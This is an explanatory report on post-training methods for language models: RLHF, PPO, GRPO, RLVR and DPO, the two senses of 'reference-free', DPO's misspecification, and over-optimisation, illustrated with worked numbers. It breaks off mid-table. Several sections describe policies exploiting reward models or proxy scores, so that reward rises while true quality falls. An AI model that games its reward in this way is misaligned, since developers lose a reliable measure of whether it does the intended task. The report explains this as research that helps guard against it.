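# Direct preference optimisation and reference-free grading in training language models to reason

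## How language models are trained after pretraining, and what "reference-free" means

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which is called pretraining. The pretrained model continues text fluently but follows instructions poorly, so developers train it further on narrower data. All training after pretraining is called post-training.

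Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a post-training method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for the usual procedure, which needed a separate network to score answers and a reinforcement learning algorithm to raise the scores. DPO has since become a routine stage of post-training. *WildTrace* (2026) describes the typical recipe as supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), two openly documented model families, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, follow that order. Commercial practice is less orderly, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes leading models as the product of many rounds of training.

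Researchers now also use DPO and competing methods to train models on mathematics, code and logic. In that work, "reference-free" has two unrelated meanings, both of which depend on how the older procedure works.

### From demonstrations to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the three steps OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Most later work starts from these steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to reproduce them token by token. SFT needs only one network in memory, the one being trained. This report calls that network the *policy*, written π, when treating the language model as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

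Fine-tuning on demonstrations can only teach a model to imitate what people wrote. People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one, so the second step is to collect comparisons. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine model answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. A prompt with one of these pairs is called a *preference pair*, and its two answers are labelled chosen and rejected. The labels are noisy because the contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

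The comparisons then have to become a score. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each answer has a single underlying score r and that the gap between two scores fixes the odds of preferring one answer:

p(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing. The assumption fails for a group of labellers who on balance prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, because no set of scores can represent those preferences.

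A *reward model* is a network fitted to this formula. OpenAI and others take the fine-tuned model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the preference pairs. This stage again needs one trained network in memory. OpenAI chose a reward model with 6 billion parameters, partly because training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

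### Reinforcement learning with a frozen copy

In the last step the policy writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its objective has two terms:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer sampled from the policy, and π_ref is the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model taken after supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from that copy. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over answers sampled from the policy, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the reference model gives a short answer a probability of 0.1 and the policy now gives it 0.4. The log ratio is about 1.39, so with β = 0.1 the penalty lowers the answer's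 reward by about 0.14.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's answers similar to those the reward model was fitted to, because the reward model is accurate only on such answers. It also keeps the answers varied, since without the penalty the policy might settle on a single high-scoring answer.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the algorithm that OpenAI used to pursue this objective. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it for simulated robots and Atari games. Applied to a language model, one round goes like this:

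1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the program records the probability of each token it chose.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer, and the program subtracts the KL penalty token by token.
3. A second trained network, the value model, estimates at each token how much reward the rest of the answer will bring. The difference between what happened and what the value model predicted gives the token's *advantage* A, positive if things went better than expected.
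4. The optimiser raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers the others, typically making several passes over the same batch.

Several passes over old data can push the policy too far, so PPO clips the update. Let ρ be the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the answer was written. PPO maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

With ε = 0.2, if a token had probability 0.50 and a positive advantage, raising its probability above 0.60 does not increase the training objective any further. If its advantage is negative, the same is true of lowering its probability below 0.40. Schulman and colleagues tested this setting on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with this setting and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty.

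Clipping and the KL penalty are easy to confuse because both compare the policy with an earlier version of itself. Clipping uses the version that generated the current batch, which the program replaces every round, while the KL penalty uses the frozen reference model. A policy can therefore stay within the clipping range at every step and still end up very far from where it started.

This training uses a lot of memory because it holds four networks at once: the policy, the value model, the reward model and the reference model (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*).

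### GRPO: a group average in place of the value model

The value model is usually about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train well when the only score arrives at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without it. For each question the policy writes a group of answers, 64 in the DeepSeekMath runs, and the group's own average becomes the expectation against which the program judges each one:

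A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two of eight answers to a question are right (reward 1) and six are wrong (reward 0), the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, whereas PPO's value model would give each token its own. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes no learning signal.

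GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and, in its original form, the reference model, but it subtracts the KL term directly in the loss rather than from the rewards. The iterative variant in DeepSeekMath resets the reference model to the current policy at the start of each round, so the reference model is frozen only within a round.

DPO's loss compares the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the chosen and rejected answers. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that DPO needs no reward model, value model or fresh answers during training.

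| Stage | Networks in training | Frozen networks alongside |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | policy | none |
| Reward-model fitting | reward model | none |
| PPO with a reward model | policy, value model | reward model, reference model |
| GRPO with a reward model | policy | reward model, reference model |
| GRPO with an automatic check | policy | reference model, or none if the KL term goes |
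| DPO | policy | reference model |

### What is different about reasoning tasks

A worked solution to a mathematics problem can run to thousands of tokens, and one wrong step can invalidate it. If a solution takes 20 steps and each is right 98% of the time, independently of the others, all 20 are right only about 67% of the time. With 50 steps, this falls to about 36%. A score for the whole answer gives little indication of where an error is.

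One remedy is to score every step. *DeepSeekMath* found that step-level rewards worked better than a single reward at the end. Good step labels are hard to get, though. The same paper estimates that around 20% of the annotations in PRM800K, a carefully labelled set of solution steps, are wrong.

A program can often check the result of a reasoning task. *Tulu 3* (2024) gave training with such checks its current name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. For mathematics, the policy commonly writes its reasoning and then a final answer in a marked box, and the reward is 1 if that answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise, as in *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026). For code, the check is a test suite.

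The attraction of RLVR is a cleaner signal. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) attributes the choice of RLVR to the fact that every training prompt had an unambiguous programmatic check, which removed the need for a reward model whose noise could dominate the updates. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model, also kept neural reward models out of their first, reasoning-focused stage of reinforcement learning because they feared the policy would learn to exploit them. According to Wang and colleagues, the developers added such models only in a later stage that also covered helpfulness and safety.

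Checking the final answer only partly measures the quality of the reasoning. A solution in which two errors cancel gets full marks, while a long, nearly perfect one with a mistake in the last line gets none.

### Two meanings of "reference-free"

For example, suppose the policy writes two solutions to the problem 17 × 24, whose answer is 408. The first calculates 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then adds them to get 408. The second miscalculates 17 × 4 as 58 and gets 398.

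Researchers call two things in an ordinary training set-up a reference. The first is the answer key, which lists the answer 408. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), for example, defines the reward of an output "given a reference answer". The second is the frozen model, the π_ref of the RLHF objective. If the frozen model gives the correct solution a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the policy now gives it 4 in 1,000, the ratio of four measures how far the policy has moved on this solution.

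If the frozen model is removed but the answer key is kept, the program can still build a correct preference pair, because the key still marks 408 as right and 398 as wrong. But the loss can use only the policy's current probability of 4 in 1,000. It can't compare that with the original 1 in 1,000, so it no longer measures how far the policy has drifted. This is called *reference-model-free training*, and SimPO and ORPO are the best-known preference losses of this kind.

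If we take away the answer key but keep the frozen model, the program can still measure how far the policy has moved, but it needs another basis for preferring one solution to another. It might take a vote. If five of eight sampled solutions end in 398 and three in 408, the correct answer, the vote rewards the wrong answer, and training makes the mistake more common. The KL penalty doesn't protect against this mistake, because it is the same for a given shift towards 398 as for an equal shift towards 408. This is *reference-answer-free grading*, in which the grade isn't checked against a known correct answer, whether it comes from a vote, from another model acting as judge or from the policy's own confidence.

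Whether a method uses a frozen reference model is independent of whether it uses an answer key. DPO on pairs sorted with an answer key uses both, SimPO on the same pairs uses only the key, and GRPO with majority voting and a KL term uses only the frozen model. Many recent reinforcement learning runs have also dropped the frozen model but kept the key. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits the KL term and scores answers with a rule-based verifier, and Wang and colleagues report that OLMo 3 and Mistral's reasoning model Magistral were also trained without the KL term. Those runs still clip their updates, which limits how fast the model changes but not how far it can move from its starting point in total.

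### Over-optimisation and three senses of stability

Any training score is a stand-in for what the developers want. *Over-optimisation* occurs when further training raises that score while true quality stalls or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which true reward must fall. It also describes a consensus remedy, which is to hold the policy within a fixed divergence from a reference policy. On this view the frozen reference model is a safeguard, although Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty in their experiments acted much like stopping the run early.

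Rafailov and colleagues call RLHF "often unstable" and DPO "stable". "Stability" is a less precise term, and readers can interpret the contrast in at least three ways.

The most obvious is that the run does not collapse. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on small-budget reinforcement learning, Verma (2026) recalls a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30. Entropy is the spread of the policy's choices. Once it is gone, the policy writes nearly the same thing every time and has little left to learn from.

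A method can also be called stable if its results do not depend heavily on its settings, though its best achievable performance may still be low. Ivison and colleagues found that PPO's performance depended on the value of β, which needed tuning. When continued reinforcement learning became unstable for the language model *Limite 1B* (2026), its developers blamed their own settings, which combined a high learning rate with answers written largely by older versions of the policy.

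Training is stable in the last sense if accuracy on held-out problems, meaning problems kept out of training, does not fall as training continues. This kind of failure is the easiest to miss because the run can otherwise look normal. Verma describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. That run was stable in the first sense because it never collapsed, but it was over-optimised because reward and accuracy moved in opposite directions. Held-out accuracy can also fall without over-optimisation, as when a bad update damages the policy and the training reward drops too.

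## How DPO replaces the reward model with the policy

RLHF fits a reward model to preference pairs, then uses reinforcement learning to find a policy that scores well under it. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known formula that gives the best policy for any reward function. Solving it for the reward expresses the reward function in terms of the policy. Developers can then train the policy directly on the preference pairs, using the loss they would otherwise use for a reward model.

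### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

Both terms of the RLHF objective, E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), are averages over the policy's own answers, so they fit inside a single average. Dividing by −β turns the task from maximising the objective into minimising

E[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β]

Now take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by exp(r/β), and rescale so that the results add up to 1:

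π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The normalising term Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers y. The quantity to minimise can be written as KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x), averaged over prompts. Z(x) does not depend on the policy π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π and π* are identical. So the best policy is π*, which is the reference model with its probabilities shifted towards high-reward answers.

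Suppose a problem has only two possible answers. The reference model gives the right one a probability of 0.2 and the wrong one 0.8, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 0.5, the right answer's probability is multiplied by e² ≈ 7.39, which gives 1.48 before rescaling, while the wrong answer's stays at 0.80. Z is their sum, 2.28, so the optimal policy gives the right answer a probability of 1.48/2.28 ≈ 0.65. With β = 0.1, that probability is 0.9998. An answer with a reference probability of zero would stay at zero whatever its reward.

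Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model. Even for ten-token answers from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the sum has about 10⁴⁷ terms. Rafailov and colleagues avoid the problem by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

In the two-answer example with β = 0.5, the right answer's first term is about 0.59 and its second term is about 0.41, which add up to its reward of 1.

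The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. The two answers in a preference pair share a prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and it cancels. With y_w for the chosen answer and y_l for the rejected one, this leaves

p(y_w beats y_l) = σ(β log(π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

The optimal policy π* is still unknown. DPO puts the policy being trained, π_θ, in its place and adjusts the network's weights θ to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The loss, averaged over all pairs, is

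L_DPO = −log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), except that β log(π_θ/π_ref) replaces r. This expression is called the *implicit reward*, written r̂.

### Which rewards a policy can represent

The implicit reward lacks the β log Z(x) term, so it differs from the original reward by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions that differ in this way equivalent, and show that they give the same Bradley–Terry probabilities and the same optimal policy. In the two-answer example, the original rewards are 1 and 0, and the implicit rewards are 0.59 and −0.41. Both answers' rewards fall by 0.41, so the two reward functions are equivalent.

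Theorem 1 of the DPO paper shows that if β is positive and the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero, then every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form β log(π/π_ref). A further result shows that each class contains only one reward of this form. DPO can therefore score answers through the policy and still represent any preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward can.

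The theorem allows π to be any probability distribution, but a neural network with a fixed number of weights can express only some distributions. The theorem also concerns which rewards exist and doesn't determine which one training will find.

### The gradient, with one pair worked through

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β · σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) · [∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)]

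The optimiser steps against the gradient, so the bracketed term raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected answer's. The σ factor is a weight between 0 and 1 that scales the pair's gradient. It is close to 1 when the implicit reward strongly favours the rejected answer and close to 0 when it strongly favours the chosen one. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5 and a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate when they trained without the weight.

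Here is one pair partway through training, with β = 0.1. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so even a good answer has a large negative value. A log-probability of −42 means a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹.

| Answer | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, policy | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −42 | −40 | +2 | +0.2 |
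| Rejected | −41 | −45 | −4 | −0.4 |

The margin between the implicit rewards is 0.2 − (−0.4) = 0.6. The loss is −log σ(0.6) ≈ 0.44, and the gradient weight is σ(−0.6) ≈ 0.35. If the policy's log-probabilities had moved the other way, to −44 for the chosen answer and −37 for the rejected one, the margin would be −0.6, the loss 1.04 and the weight 0.65, almost twice as large. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so it can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less likely, provided the rejected answer's log-probability falls further.

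The example also shows that a small β lets the policy move further from the reference model, as it does in RLHF. For the implicit rewards to predict the chosen answer with 95% confidence, the margin has to reach about 3. The two log-probability changes must then differ by 30 if β = 0.1, but only by 6 if β = 0.5.

### What DPO removes and what it keeps

For each pair of answers, DPO needs only four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference model. It doesn't need a reward model, a value model or newly sampled answers. The reference model never changes, so its two log-probabilities can be computed in advance.

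DPO still needs pairs of answers with preference labels, a reference model and β. In the standard recipe, the reference model generates two answers to each prompt and people choose between them. When the pairs come from another model, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the chosen answers and use the result as the reference, so that it roughly matches the data.

DPO changes part of RLHF's safeguard against drift from the reference model. PPO measures drift on answers the policy currently generates, while DPO compares the policy with the reference model only on the answers in the dataset.

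### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO in 2023 on three writing tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. None of the tasks involved mathematics, code or logic.

In the most controlled test, GPT-2-large continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, which favoured positive continuations. This let the researchers plot true reward against KL divergence over 22 training runs. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, beating even versions of PPO that received the classifier's true scores instead of a learned reward.

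GPT-4 judged each model's summaries of Reddit posts against human-written ones. It preferred DPO's summaries about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, each at its best sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is). Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. When the same models summarised news articles, which they had not been trained on, DPO's summaries were preferred to the human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's 26%.

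The dialogue test is weaker evidence about PPO because the only PPO model the researchers had for this task never beat the untuned base model. As a rough proxy for PPO, they used a compute-heavy method that samples 128 answers and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. DPO roughly matched this method and improved on the chosen answers in Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. DPO's win rate fell slightly later in training, and the researchers left open whether this was over-optimisation.

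### When the policy cannot express the optimum

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, presents RLHF and DPO as two views of the same problem. The derivation supports this, provided that the network can express π* and the preference data cover the answers that matter. Coverage matters because the loss constrains only the answers in the preference pairs, so probability can move to answers that no pair contains.

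Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study what happens when the network cannot express π*. A language model has far fewer weights than there are possible answers, so its implicit rewards make up only a small part of all reward functions. If the true reward lies outside that part, DPO fits the nearest reward the policy can express. Which reward is nearest depends on the dataset, because pairs that people compared more often count for more.

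Their main example has one prompt, three answers and a policy with a single weight θ. The probabilities of answers A, B and C are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. The reference model has θ = 0, so each answer starts with a probability of one third. The true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, so B is the best answer. Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely, and lowering it does the reverse, so no value of θ raises both A and B relative to C.

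Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. People prefer A, and DPO can raise A relative to C only by making θ positive, which also lowers B. With β = 10, θ ends up near 0.1, and A, B and C get probabilities of 36.7%, 30.1% and 33.2%. B, the best answer, is now the least likely, and the average true reward has fallen from 1 to 0.97. RLHF with an accurate reward model would set θ to about −0.05 and raise the average to 1.02. DPO would reach the same θ if most comparisons were between A and B.

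Gopalan and colleagues assume unlimited labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and a loss minimised exactly, so neither bad data nor poor optimisation causes the failure. The reference model also gives every answer a fair chance, so full coverage does not guarantee a good result. Their general theorems rely on an approximation that holds only when β is large and the policy stays close to the reference model, whereas Rafailov and colleagues used a default β of 0.1. In the three-answer example, however, the wrong ranking appears at any β, because θ enters the loss only multiplied by β.

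Their fix, AuxDPO, gives each answer in the training data an extra trainable number and adds it to the implicit reward inside the loss. A penalty steers these numbers towards patterns that would leave RLHF's best policy unchanged. In the example, such patterns add equal amounts to A and B. At θ = −0.05, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are about −0.5, 0.5 and 0, and adding 1.5 to both A and B gives the true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. AuxDPO can then fit the comparisons between A and C without pushing θ the wrong way.

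Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in many subjects. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs made from MMLU-Pro questions, accuracy on held-out questions rose from 25.4% to 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. The gap was smaller on mathematics questions, where DPO scored 29.0% and AuxDPO 30.8%. The gaps were wider after training on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat preferences. DPO then reached 27.1% overall and 16.5% on mathematics, while AuxDPO reached 39.3% and 22.3%. DPO also made the model worse in law and history, where AuxDPO improved it. The experiments compare AuxDPO only with DPO and two of its variants, so they don't test whether it matches RLHF on a language model, as the theory predicts.

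### Which method suffers from which limitation

A reward model can also be too limited, which hurts RLHF rather than DPO. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out which method does better in each case, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. They judge each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
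|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the optimum | Both reach the optimum | DPO is as good or better |
| Policy cannot express the optimum | RLHF is as good or better | Either can win |

One of their examples is equivalent to the one-weight policy above with rewards of 1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. If people compare all three pairs equally often, the preference for A over C pushes θ up and the preference for B over C pushes it down by the same amount. Under DPO, the policy therefore stays at the reference model and keeps giving C, the worthless answer, a third of the time. RLHF with β = 0.1 would move θ far in one direction and put nearly all the probability on one of the two good answers. Collecting new comparisons on the policy's current answers does not always close this kind of gap between DPO and RLHF, even with a sampling scheme designed for DPO.

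In the opposite case, the policy is flexible but the reward model is restricted and must score C halfway between A and B. The best fit is then a constant reward, so RLHF does not improve the policy, while DPO finds the optimum. This case matters in practice because developers often use a reward model much smaller than the policy, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

Shi and colleagues suspect that a policy is usually more limited than a reward model of the same size, because it has a more complicated function to learn. A reward model scores a finished answer once, while a DPO policy has to spread the same judgement over the tokens, so that each token's probability reflects how well answers that begin this way tend to turn out.

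DPO may also need more data than training a reward model. Shi and colleagues consider two-token answers and a reward that depends on only k of d features. With n preference pairs, they prove that a reward model's error can shrink in proportion to k log d / n, while DPO's shrinks no faster than d/n. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, and ignoring constants, that is 69/n against 1,000/n. The advantage depends on an estimator that searches for the few relevant features, which is generally impractical in high dimensions. For a practical alternative, they prove only a rate of √(k log d / n). Their lower limit for DPO applies only when n is at least roughly d², and in that range the practical rate is no better than d/n. So the theorem shows that a reward model *can* need far less data, but it doesn't establish that ordinary reward-model training does.

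Their small-scale experiments fit the theory. They trained GPT-2-large, with 774 million parameters, on safety preferences and used an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. RLHF beat an online version of DPO when they froze the first half of the policy's layers, but DPO did better when they restricted the reward model instead. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 training examples, explicit reward models outperformed DPO's implicit rewards as the data shrank.

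Shi and colleagues also attribute the 2023 sentiment result to a weak reward model, since Rafailov and colleagues had trained theirs from GPT-2-large for only three epochs. That can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also beat the PPO runs that used the true reward. A perfect optimiser given the true reward could not have lost to DPO, so PPO must have fallen short of the optimum in those runs.

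As a remedy, Shi and colleagues suggest fitting reward differences with a squared error, on answers drawn from the policy that the reward would produce, to make the reward accurate where the final policy will use it. They say they do not yet have an alternative that is both theoretically grounded and effective in practice.

### When the reference model strongly prefers the wrong answer

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points to a different problem. DPO rewards the policy for improving on the reference model, but an improved policy can still give the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one. Suppose the reference model's log-probability for the rejected answer is 10 higher than for the chosen one, and training narrows this gap by 6. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.6 and the loss is 0.44, as in the worked example, but the policy is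 still e⁴ ≈ 55 times as likely to write the rejected answer as the chosen one.

DPO and RLHF seem to pursue the same objective in such cases, judging by the algebra of Yang and colleagues, who conclude the opposite. If the true rewards differ by 0.6, the RLHF optimum, like DPO's, closes the gap by exactly 6 and still prefers the rejected answer. Both methods fail because their shared objective holds the policy near a reference model that was badly wrong.

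Further training may correct the ranking if every label favours the same answer, because the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. A larger initial gap makes this harder. With a gap of 10, the gradient weight is still 0.27 when the gap closes. With a gap of 50, it is only 0.007 at that point, so the updates become very small before the ranking changes.

Their repair, constrained preference optimisation, subtracts an extra margin inside the loss, so that improving on the reference model is no longer enough. One version sets a larger margin for pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, the basic version had a win rate of 32.6% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat requests, compared with 28.9% for DPO. Those tests cover conversation, so they don't show whether the repair helps with reasoning.

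### Ranking solutions without being able to write them

Even a policy that can express the right reward may learn a different one from limited data. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same starting models, on the same pairs and with the same loss. The explicit models compute a score from the network's internal representation of the answer, while the implicit ones score the answer with β log(π_θ/π_ref), as DPO does.

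The implicit models relied more than the explicit models on the particular tokens in an answer. Raising the implicit reward of one answer can leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged or lower it, because the paraphrase uses different tokens. Across six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the implicit models tended to rank answers less accurately when the researchers paraphrased or translated them. On two mathematics datasets and one code dataset, however, they did as well as the explicit models or better.

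DPO uses the same model to write solutions and to judge them, but the model can judge solutions accurately even when it cannot solve the problem. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but hard to find. After training, the implicit reward model picked the valid route in 99.3% of unseen pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward model. When used as a generator, the same model produced no valid routes.

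A DPO run can rank held-out pairs almost perfectly while the model remains unable to solve the problems, because the loss depends only on how much the chosen answer gains in probability relative to the rejected one. At β = 0.1, a margin of 0.6 requires a relative gain of only e⁶ ≈ 400. If the reference model wrote a correct solution once in a billion attempts, even a 400-fold increase would leave it at one in 2.5 million.

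## Over-optimisation when there is no reward model

Experiments since 2024 show that DPO over-optimises even though it trains no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. Their method comes from Gao and colleagues, who measured over-optimisation in ordinary RLHF.

Human judgements are too expensive to collect throughout a training run, so Gao and colleagues let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers fitted smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to those labels. They then trained a policy against a proxy with PPO and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. A short formula describes the gold score:

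R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. This β is different from the β that sets the strength of the KL penalty in RLHF and DPO.

The score peaks where log d = α/β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it peaks at d ≈ 2.7, a KL divergence of about 7.4. By d ≈ 7.4, a KL divergence of about 55, the policy is no better than when it started. Lowering the fitted β to 0.4 moves the peak to a KL divergence of about 20 and makes it about a third higher. Larger proxy reward models had a similar effect, because α stayed nearly constant as the proxy grew while the gold scores improved. A larger policy did not help in the same way, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

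Gao and colleagues also warn against comparing KL divergences across methods. Sampling 1,000 answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score gives a KL divergence of only about 5.9, while PPO reaches a similar improvement only at a much higher KL divergence. So if a DPO curve starts to fall at a lower KL divergence than a PPO curve, DPO has not necessarily over-optimised sooner.

### The same rise and fall under DPO

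In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in DPO and two related losses, IPO (identity preference optimisation) and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration). All three losses depend on the margin m between the two implicit rewards. DPO uses −log σ(m), IPO uses (m − 1)² and SLiC uses max(0, 1 − m).

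| Margin | DPO loss | IPO loss | SLiC loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 4 | 0 |

Once the margin passes 1, DPO still increases it, SLiC stops changing it and IPO reduces it. IPO's designers argued that DPO does not effectively enforce its KL constraint. Most datasets label each pair only once, so the data seem to show that people always prefer the chosen answer. At any β, DPO's loss on such a pair approaches zero only as the rejected answer's probability vanishes relative to the chosen one's.

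The researchers used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on summaries of Reddit posts and then trained it for one epoch (one pass through the data) on about 92,000 preference pairs. For each loss and model size, they tried seven values of β, which sets the strength of the constraint, making 63 combinations in all. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones on 256 held-out posts, and the researchers used the win rate in place of the gold score.

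Under all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The loosely constrained runs often did best after only a quarter of the epoch, roughly 23,000 pairs, and then got worse as they drifted further from the reference model. Overfitting to repeated examples is unlikely to explain the decline, because each run saw every pair at most once.

With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a small dip between two checkpoints could be noise. But the pattern recurred across losses and model sizes, which is stronger evidence than any single curve. It also appeared when the researchers trained Google's Gemma 2 2B on dialogue preferences with DPO and SLiC.

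Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the formula. The good fit is therefore weak evidence that DPO and PPO fail for the same reason.

IPO over-optimised less than DPO and SLiC and ended at lower KL divergences for the same β. The other two performed similarly, which suggests that it is not enough for a loss to stop rewarding larger margins. The 1B model drifted furthest and got worse almost immediately, while the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues had found that larger reward models helped but that policy size made little difference. These results need not conflict, because a DPO policy is also its own reward model, so enlarging it enlarges both.

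### Many policies fit the same preferences

In RLHF, the usual explanation for over-optimisation is that the policy produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on and exploits the reward model's mistakes. DPO generates no answers during training, so over-optimisation in DPO needs a different explanation. Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to how little the loss constrains the policy.

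Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-probability changes, it stays the same if both answers become half as likely. If their probabilities were 0.02 and 0.01, halving them frees 0.015, which has to go to other answers. The loss is the same whether that probability goes to a good summary or to nonsense. A preference dataset contains at most a few of the huge number of possible answers to each prompt, so the loss leaves nearly all answers unconstrained in this way.

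Their simplest example has one prompt and three answers, A, B and C. One person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has graded C. The reference model gives each answer a probability of one third. The total loss is −log σ(m) − log σ(−m), where m is A's implicit reward minus B's. It reaches its minimum of 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39 at m = 0, so every policy that makes A and B equally likely is optimal.

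| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.39 |
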